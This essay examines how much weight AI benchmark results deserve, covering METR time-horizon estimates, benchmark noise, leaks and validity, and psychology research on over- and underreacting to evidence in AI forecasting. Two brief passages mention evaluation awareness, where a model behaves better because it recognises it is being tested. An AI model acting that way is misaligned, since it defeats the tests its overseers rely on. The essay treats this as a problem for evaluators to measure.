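In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR researcher identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The suite has only about 230 tasks to cover work that takes humans from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from five tasks that involve work such as making code faster. The problem was worse in the original suite. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from that period, pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in the two-to-four-hour range was based on six samples, mostly from hacking contests. A developer could therefore raise a model's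 horizon by training it on hacking contests.

Results also vary from run to run, so METR repeats each task, but adding tasks can improve precision more. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, running every task six times instead of once would reduce the standard error of its success rate by only 15%, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that almost all benchmark reports give accuracy without any check on whether the system answers the same way when asked again.

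Leaked test questions would also produce a drop in performance on private tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model was also unusually good at other optimisation tasks, so METR's researcher suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a result. Mitchell says leaks seem to be fairly common elsewhere, and a model can also benefit from having seen similar questions. One way to check is to change the questions. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis took letter puzzles on which GPT-3 had matched or beaten people and rewrote them with a reordered alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

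Prompting and tools can move a score in either direction. In late 2025, models did far better on the ARC benchmark's visual puzzles when researchers presented each grid as rows of numbers instead of an image. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on one set, but its estimated computing cost was nearly $5,000 per task, more than the official contest allowed. METR tunes its set-up on a separate group of tasks before the main test and checks whether the model had a large enough computing budget.

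Saturation is harder to fix. Once a model solves nearly everything in a suite, a much better model can hardly score higher, so the score cannot distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC. On METR's suite, saturation made the estimate for Opus 4.6 depend heavily on how METR analysed the data:

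| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks paradoxical because improving the model's record shortens its horizon. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and without very long tasks to keep the far end low, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

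The noise correction adjusts for errors in the human times. A single person's time is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, and an estimate is usually within a factor of four. Tasks at the top of the range are more likely to be there because someone overestimated their length, so models that solve them get too much credit. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain and could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

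The bottom row is below the 6.5 hours that the trend implied, so on that analysis Opus 4.6 was not a surprise, although the same corrections might also lower the Opus 4.5 figure that the 6.5 hours is based on. The weighting formula assumes that a measurement is as likely to be too high as too low. But for Opus 4.6, most of the reasonable alternatives gave a lower number, so even 7.7 hours may have been too high.

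### Scores that reach the public together

Developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a company runs five equally noisy tests of the same ability and announces only the best score. On average, that score will be about 1.2 standard errors too high, and a reader who treats it as an ordinary measurement will overreact. METR reduces this problem by publishing an estimate for any public model once it is confident in the number. But its capacity is limited, and in the spring of 2026 it had no time-horizon estimates for some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

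Companies can also withhold the evidence behind a published conclusion. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. METR lists the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't judge the strength of that evidence for themselves, and METR's researchers say that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

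Several scores published together also tend to give less information than the same number of independent scores. Before METR had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours from the model's results on other benchmarks. Across 14 earlier models, a combined score from those benchmarks accounted for 97.7% of the variation in METR's horizons, so a reader who had already seen the other scores could learn little more from METR's. This doesn't show that the benchmarks share the same errors, because stronger models do better on almost everything.

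Treating benchmarks as independent when they share errors can lead to updating far too much. If five benchmarks each had the measurement error of 0.64 used above, and their errors were independent, their average should get a weight of 0.66. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because all five consist mostly of well-specified coding problems, the right weight would be about 0.32, barely more than the 0.28 for one benchmark alone.

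### When a precise score measures the wrong thing

All these errors affect how accurately a score measures performance on a certain kind of task. Validity is whether that performance reflects the ability people care about. Adding tasks of the same kind reduces noise but doesn't improve validity. Suppose a reader wants to know how long a task AI can handle in an ordinary job, and thinks the log of the ratio between that length and the benchmark horizon has a standard deviation of 1. With the same prior spread of 0.4, even a perfectly precise benchmark score should get a weight of only 0.14.

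A model can answer correctly without having the ability a benchmark is meant to test. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other models simplified ARC puzzles and asked them to explain the rule behind each solution. When the models solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The remaining answers relied on a wrong rule or on an accidental pattern in the examples. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), the information scientist Angelina Wang says that benchmarks in general test specific tasks well but not underlying abilities. In safety evaluations, a model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, which is known as evaluation awareness.

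The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily at longer lengths. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the past trend in time horizons a less reliable basis for expectations, because some of the growth came from the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

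Tests on real work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

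### Naam's comparison with company data

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how well coding agents do on research tasks inside the company. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

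Three days later the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data, and similar figures from Google, to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the best-known charts of AI progress mislead people. Naam compared horizons at 80% success. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

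Part of the gap comes from measuring horizons at 80% success. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about 15 times its 80% horizon. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents look much closer to METR's work week, though their horizon is still less than a tenth of it.

The benchmark figures in Naam's ratios are also extrapolations. They are Epoch index scores converted into METR horizons, at lengths where METR had warned its suite was no longer reliable. In the essay, Naam responds to critics who doubted that the index was the right measure, and to others who suggested that Anthropic might simply be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison.

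Naam also lists the objection that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to solve 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as flat as that of Opus 4.6, this alone would shorten the 80% horizon about tenfold. That would explain much of a 33-fold gap, but not the slow growth, because a constant share of impossible tasks shortens every horizon by the same factor. The slow growth could still be misleading if employees gave agents harder work as the models improved.

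METR had not claimed that its horizons apply to ordinary jobs. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and compares its human times with those of a new hire who lacks context. Its November update added work that requires more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The best designs had nevertheless improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Naam's critique is strongest against people who read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of anyone's job, and weaker as evidence that progress on METR's own kind of task has been slow.

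### How well developers judge their own speed

If benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, asking people how much AI helps them may not be reliable either. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, METR had sixteen experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

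The developers' estimates of their time with AI were too low by about a third. After weeks of experience, they had changed their forecast by only four percentage points, though the actual effect was 43 points away from it. They never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no clear feedback to learn from, and their small update need not mean they were stubborn.

The measured slowdown was a noisy result about one small group using the tools of early 2025, and it was soon out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer data suggest a material speed-up, but the trial no longer worked well. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. This left the tasks that AI helped with least, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Many developers were also running several agents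 at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Reports from AI company staff need the same caution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called METR's assessment of Anthropic the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. METR had found capabilities at Anthropic improving about twice as fast as in the previous year, and thought AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra calculated that, to have this effect, AI would have to be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. She noted that this was surprisingly close to the roughly twelvefold speedup Anthropic staff had informally reported. The agreement is weak support, because her calculation depends on rough assumptions about how much labour and computing each contribute to progress, and she regarded the result as very uncertain. If the staff overestimated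 by the same factor as the developers in the trial, the real speedup would be eightfold, which is also within the range she considered plausible. Their error could also be larger, and nobody outside the company can tell.

METR has since piloted a design that avoids both self-reports and the problem of developers holding tasks back. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task, and because it compares two AI models with each other, it cannot show how much either one helps compared with working alone.

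## Why people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 should have made a careful reader only slightly more confident that AI progress had sped up. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how much people actually change their beliefs when they see evidence. They have mostly done this by drawing poker chips from urns, because the experimenter fills the urns and so knows exactly how strong the evidence is.

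### Grether's regression

Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum. In 1980 the economist David Grether used this to measure people's errors, with a regression that amounts to

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds.

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, c and d both equal 1. If c is below 1, a person treats the evidence as weaker than it is, and if c is above 1, as stronger. It is rare for d to be above 1. If d is below 1, the person gives too little weight to prior beliefs, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

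Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, retells an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The chance that this is the mostly red urn is 97%, but most people say 70% or 80%. An answer of 70% is what a single red chip would justify, which makes c exactly a quarter. (The two urns were equally likely at the start, so the log prior odds are zero and d has no effect.)

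Benjamin pooled the results of 16 papers that set problems like this one. The average c was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. After seeing just one chip, people did much better, with an average c of 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. The estimate of d was 0.60, and payment did not improve it.

People did worse with larger samples mainly because they looked at the proportions in a sample and gave too little weight to its size. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one-third. They asked how likely it was that a sample came from the first deck if two-thirds of its cards were marked *a*. For samples of 6, 12 and 60 cards, the correct probabilities are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. This is an extreme case of variance neglect. In later experiments people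 took some account of sample size, though not enough.

People overreacted to evidence when the competing hypotheses made similar predictions. In an experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky, participants saw ten successes in twelve draws. If the two possible success rates were 60% and 25%, the median participant was 90% sure of the higher rate and should have been 99.9% sure. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the median participant was 85% sure and should have been 80% sure.

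### A middling default

Few earlier experiments had used very weak evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) proposed an explanation for both errors and tested it on a much wider range of signals. They argue that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs, but not how far. For example, a good poll raises a candidate's chances, but it is hard to say by how much. Someone who knows only that the news is good will make the same moderate revision every time, which is too much for weak news and too little for strong news. Most people have a rough idea of a signal's strength, but because they know it is rough, they adjust their estimate towards a moderate value.

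If S is the true strength of a signal, measured as the size of its log likelihood ratio, people on average respond as if the strength were

perceived strength = k × S^β,

with β between 0 and 1. A β of 1 means full sensitivity to strength, and a β of 0 means the same reaction to everything. In the model, β is the variance of signal strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the person's error in judging them. The weight on a noisy benchmark score has the same form. The other parameter, k, depends partly on how strong the person expects signals to be.

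In the main abstract experiment, 500 people saw one card from a green or a purple deck and gave the chance that it came from each. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the arithmetic awkward. Augenblick and colleagues estimated k at 0.88 and β at 0.76. For someone who starts at 50%, these values imply the following:

| True likelihood ratio | Perceived likelihood ratio | Correct belief | Predicted belief |
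|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52% | 54% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 83% | 78% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% |

People overreacted to signals with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. In percentage points, though, the error on a single weak signal is tiny, while the error on a strong one is large enough to affect a decision. When the two decks were identical, so that the signal carried no information, 96% of answers stayed at exactly 50%. A follow-up with 500 more participants and unequal priors gave similar results, with the switch to underreaction at a ratio slightly above 2.

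In the next experiment, Augenblick and colleagues used basketball instead of cards. They told 500 fans a team's true chance of winning at some point in a game, then asked for a new estimate after each of several made or missed shots. A basket in the last minutes is much stronger evidence of who will win than one in the first quarter. The fans understood this, but they gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight that historical data justified and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the justified weight, for a β of only 0.41.

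For basketball, the estimated turning point is a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, far below the 1.8 for cards, so overreaction does not stop at a fixed strength of evidence. This may be because people's default depends on the evidence they are used to, and most baskets barely change a team's chances of winning. If the same is true in AI, a researcher who mostly reads about small leaderboard gains will have a low default and underreact even to moderately strong results.

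Betting and financial markets have higher stakes, but nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. Augenblick and colleagues avoided this problem by using a property of Bayesian beliefs. These beliefs change only when the person learns something, so their movement should, on average, equal the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p). If a probability rises from 50% to 60% and then falls back to 50%, the movement is 0.02 but uncertainty has not fallen. One such case doesn't show overreaction, but if movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average over thousands of games, the bettors are overreacting.

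In about 260,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, prices moved too much early in games and too little later. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in the experiment had switched. The fourth setting was options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Option prices imply probabilities for the index's value on a fixed future date. Months ahead, a day's news revealed almost nothing about that value, yet the probabilities kept moving back and forth. From roughly ten trading days before the date, they moved too little. A Bayesian's movement would rise by one unit for each additional unit of uncertainty that disappeared. Actual movement rose by 0.81 to 0.95 units in the five sports and by about 0.7 in options.

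The market results fit the theory but cannot confirm the mechanism, since base-rate neglect also produces excess movement. The experiments provide more direct evidence. Overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence were more pronounced among people whose answers were erratic or who felt less certain of them, and both weakened with practice, as expected if the cause is that people judge the strength of evidence imprecisely.

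### Neglecting the starting point

Base-rate neglect can make people overreact even when they give new evidence too little weight. As before, a researcher who gives a claim a 10% chance should move to 25% after a result with a likelihood ratio of three. If c, the weight she gives the result, is 0.70 (Benjamin's average for a single signal) and d, the weight she gives her prior, is 0.60, she will move to 37%. She overreacts because underweighting her earlier doubts raises her estimate by more than underweighting the result lowers it.

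With the same c and d, someone who started out 90% sure of a claim and then saw good evidence for it would fall to 89%, when she should have risen to 96%. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, found that real people tended to underreact to evidence they expected, and that they also sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

However, Augenblick and colleagues found little base-rate neglect, with estimates of d between 0.94 and 0.98. Their participants could hardly overlook the prior, because it depended on the number of decks on offer in the card experiment, and in the basketball experiment their previous answer was on the screen. Similarly, a researcher who has defended slow timelines for years probably doesn't forget that view when a new score comes out. Base-rate neglect seems more likely when someone reads a dramatic result on a question they have rarely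 thought about.

Keeping an earlier forecast in view may therefore help, but it may also lead people to favour evidence that agrees with it. Benjamin describes a 1969 experiment in which people gave more weight to evidence that agreed with their last answer when they could see that answer. The bias nearly vanished when the answer was hidden. In another experiment that year, reporting beliefs after every signal made no difference. This tendency to favour confirming evidence works against base-rate neglect. Benjamin suggests that it may be the stronger effect when people start near 50% and the weaker one when they start near 0% or 100%, but he knew of no experiment that had tested this.

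### Questions with more than two answers

Ba and colleagues think urn experiments mostly find underreaction because most of them use only two urns. In one of their examples, an asset is either good, with a 70% chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30% chance. If both are equally likely and the price rises, the chance that the asset is good should go from 50% to 70%. People usually raise their estimate by less. If there are also three middling kinds of asset, with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of a rise, and all five kinds are equally likely, the chance that the asset is the best kind should go only from 20% to 28% after a rise. But a price rise most readily brings the best kind to mind, so people concentrate on it and raise their estimate too much.

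On this account, people overreact because they simplify the problem by concentrating on the possibilities that fit the evidence best, and underreact because they then process the evidence imprecisely. With two possibilities there is little to simplify, so people usually underreact. In experiments with 2 to 11 bags of coloured balls, Ba and colleagues found the usual underreaction with two equally likely bags. With three, most participants overreacted, however informative the balls were, and the share who overreacted kept growing as the number of bags rose to 11. Noisy and surprising evidence also increased overreaction.

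With three or more bags, people overreacted to fairly strong signals too, which limits how far the rule about weak and strong evidence can extend. Bastianello and Imas (2026) offer a possible reconciliation in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*. The strength of a signal usually depends on several features, and people adjust their expectations only for the ones they notice. For a benchmark, the features might include the size of the gain, the number of tasks and the chance that answers had leaked. In their model, neglecting one feature leads people to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Neglecting several can make people too sensitive to another, so that they overreact to both weak and strong signals.

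Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreact when they infer a hidden state but overreact when they use the same signals to forecast future outcomes. For the asset that is either good or bad, the chance that it is good is 70% after one rise, but the chance of another rise is only 58%, because it might still be bad. Someone who answers 65% to both questions has underreacted about the asset's quality and overreacted about its next price change. An evaluator could similarly be too slow to conclude that a model has a dangerous ability and too quick to expect a high score from the next model.

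### Two positive tests

In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) described a genetic trait found in 1% of newborns. Of the babies who test positive on A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on B, 20% do. The tests are independent, given whether a baby has the trait. They asked how likely a baby who tests positive on both is to have the trait.

A positive result on test B raises the probability of the trait from 1% to 20%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 25. A positive result on test A raises it from 1% to 70%, a ratio of 231. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:99 by both ratios gives about 58 to 1, or 98.3%. In Piccione and Rubinstein's surveys, people tended to answer 14%, 20%, 45%, 70% or 76%. Answers of 20% and 70% each repeat the figure for one test, 45% is their average, and 14% is their product. The 76% answer comes from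 assuming that the trait is absent only if both tests are wrong. Only the people who gave that answer had treated each positive result as adding to the other.

Piccione and Rubinstein call such signals weak because two results that look unpersuasive separately can be strong evidence together. But likelihood ratios of 25 and 231 are very strong evidence, and they look weak only because the trait is so rare. Failing to combine the two results therefore fits the finding that people underreact to strong evidence.

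Dangerous capabilities can be rare in the same way. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model can help a novice carry out some attack. Two independent tests come back positive, and either one alone would raise the chance to 20%. Together they raise it to 86%. A reviewer who averages the two 20% estimates would stay at 20% and might conclude that the second test added nothing. If the tests share a flaw, such as the same faulty grader, the correct figure is below 86%, but probably still above 20% unless the second test mostly repeats the first.

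Averaging can also distort group decisions. Piccione and Rubinstein analysed a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Each juror combines a private impression with what the other jurors' votes would imply. If the jurors average the two, a large enough jury acquits almost everyone, including the guilty. A safety panel that must agree unanimously before calling a model dangerous might have the same problem.

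### Leaderboard gains and large jumps

None of these experiments involved AI evaluations, but each account has implications for them. Suppose a developer's new model beats a rival by a point on a popular leaderboard, and this result is 1.1 times as likely if the developer has pulled ahead as if it hasn't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that it has should move to 52% but, with the values from the card experiment, will move to 54%. The difference is small, but leaderboards change often. If ten independent results like this all favour the same developer, the correct belief is 72%, while someone who reads them one at a time and overrates each by the same proportion will reach 81%.

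Someone who sees all ten results in one table may underreact instead. Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several signals shown together than to one signal of the same total strength. For example, a reader who averaged what each result implied on its own would stay at 52%. So ten small gains that agree could make people too confident if they are announced separately, or not confident enough if they appear in one report.

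If the middling default is the main influence, we would expect people to underreact to large, well-replicated jumps. A researcher who gives a claim a 10% chance and then sees a result with a likelihood ratio of 20 should raise her estimate to 69%. With the card-experiment values, she would raise it to only 46%.

Ba and colleagues' findings suggest that people would instead overreact to the jump if it is surprising and the question has many possible answers. Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is a yes-or-no question, but human-level AI could arrive in any of dozens of years. One striking score could therefore lead the same person to underreact on the threshold and overreact on the date, putting too much weight on the earliest years. Asking a panel both questions before and after a result would be a good test of the two accounts.

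A week's AI news is weak evidence about the world in 2040 but may be fairly strong evidence about a benchmark record next month. The options data therefore suggest that such news will move forecasts for 2040 too much and forecasts for next month too little.

### When nobody knows how strong the evidence is

The participants in the card experiment had all the numbers they needed to work out the right answer. Basketball fans did not, but the experimenters could estimate the answer from years of games. For a new benchmark, neither the reader nor an outside observer has those numbers or a comparable record of past results.

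Suppose a researcher's confidence in a claim rises from 20% to 60% after she sees an evaluation score. She has treated the score as six times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. An observer who thinks it is only twice as likely will say she should have stopped at 33%. But the observer is wrong if the researcher also read the logs and found that the model solved the hardest tasks in a way that leaked answers could not explain.

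In one version of Augenblick and colleagues' model, people who overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence are doing the best they can. They know that they judge the strength of evidence badly, so they are right to pull their estimates of it towards the middle. Their revisions are errors only compared with those of someone who knows the true strength. Telling AI researchers to react more to big results would therefore be poor advice if they cannot tell which results deserve it. Repeating the test, or having someone else build a similar one, would help more.

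The model also assumes that people know which way the evidence points. They often do with capability scores, but safety results can be harder to interpret. An AI model that misbehaves less in tests than its predecessor may be better behaved in general, or it may be better at recognising tests. Augenblick and colleagues expect people's reactions to shrink towards zero when the direction is unclear. Beliefs about safety may therefore change less than beliefs about capability, even when the tests are equally informative.

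The biosecurity experts' conditional forecasts gave the virology score a likelihood ratio of about five. With the values from the card experiment, the formula reduces that to 3.5, which would still have raised the experts' median risk estimate from 0.3% to about 1%. The later survey showed no rise, though it sampled a different mix of people. If experts really did ignore the score, the tendency to treat evidence as closer to average strength than it is explains only a small part of their underreaction.

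Experience may not correct these errors in AI as well as it does in the laboratory. Benjamin describes an experiment in which people did better when they learned the correct probability after each problem than when they learned only which answer was true. In another, learning the correct probabilities eliminated underreaction, mostly within ten problems, but participants then overreacted when given a new kind of problem. AI researchers eventually find out what happened, but nobody can tell them what probability they should have given. Familiar subject matter does not reliably reduce the errors either. Accounting students underreacted less when an urn problem was presented as an accounting problem, but base-rate neglect in an experimental market grew stronger when the problem involved stocks instead of balls and urns.

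The test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to markets does not require knowing how strong the evidence was. Researchers could use it on repeated forecasts about AI, comparing how much the probabilities moved with how much uncertainty disappeared. They would need many questions, preferably on unrelated subjects. This is difficult in AI because one surprising model can move hundreds of forecasts on the same day, and together those forecasts then provide little more evidence than a single one.

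## Whether AI forecasters revised too little or too much

Outsiders can check a series of forecasts for mistakes even if they don't know how strong each piece of evidence was. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule has already used everything she knows, so she cannot expect her forecast to rise or fall on average. If she gives an event a 40% chance today but expects to say 50% next month, she should say 50% now.

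### The direction and amount of revision

One test is the direction of a forecaster's revisions. If she raises her estimate after nearly every surprise, she could have predicted the next rise and has been underreacting. Forecasts that repeatedly err in the same direction are similar evidence, as long as she had time to learn from the earlier errors.

Repeated small delays in a forecaster's expected date for human-level AI are not a sign of bias. Each month that passes without the technology rules out an early date, so even a perfectly rational forecaster will usually move her expected date back a little. The small chance that the technology arrives, which would move her date much earlier, balances these delays.

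The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed the test of movement that Augenblick and his later co-authors applied to betting and option prices. To see why it works, call the current probability p and the next one q. For a Bayesian, q equals p on average, so

average of (q − p)² = (average of q²) − p².

When a forecaster revises a probability from p to q, the squared change, (p − q)², should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). The same is true of the totals over any number of revisions.

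Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance, drops to 20%, then climbs to 60%. Her movement, the sum of her squared changes, is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. Her uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 at both the start and the end. A Bayesian who starts at 40% should expect 0.24 of movement by the time the question resolves, so this forecaster has already made most of that movement without reducing her uncertainty.

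Even so, evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. A rational forecaster has up to a three-in-four chance of falling from 40% to 20%, and from there up to a one-in-three chance of climbing to 60%, so as many as a quarter of rational forecasters could follow this path. One such path is only suggestive of overreaction, and strong evidence requires many people and many unrelated questions.

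### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters in early AI forecasting contests mostly underestimated progress. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach by June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold in July 2025.

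AI researchers were also far off on research mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

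A median of 2054 leaves some room for an early success. A researcher who spread half her probability evenly over the 30 years from 2025 to 2054 gave 2025 and 2026 about 3% combined, so a success this early is a surprise of about five bits. That is a large error, but the researchers were surveyed only once, so their answers cannot show how they revised their forecasts.

Todd joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

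Most panellists predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach about three hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had passed that by the spring. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that anything company heads promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by then.

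Many of the low forecasts could come from a single misjudgement. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older one. Someone who followed Bayes' rule and found the two trends equally likely would forecast roughly the same. When the faster trend continued, all such forecasts turned out too low, so together they count as roughly one miss.

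Todd's other reason was that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

The case for underreaction is strongest for superforecasters. Their forecasts of AI progress were too low in 2022 and again in 2025, after three years in which AI had repeatedly exceeded such forecasts. The two groups may have included different people, but the 2025 forecasters could have looked up how the earlier forecasts had fared.

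### Forecasters who already expected rapid progress

A different group did much better. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked its readers and followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

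| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

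Four of the five benchmark scores were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If each score were equally likely to land above or below the median, four or more of the five would land above it about 19% of the time, so the benchmark forecasts show no clear bias.

The forecasters' predictions for Cybench, however, were well below the actual scores. Based on their written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some ignored the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

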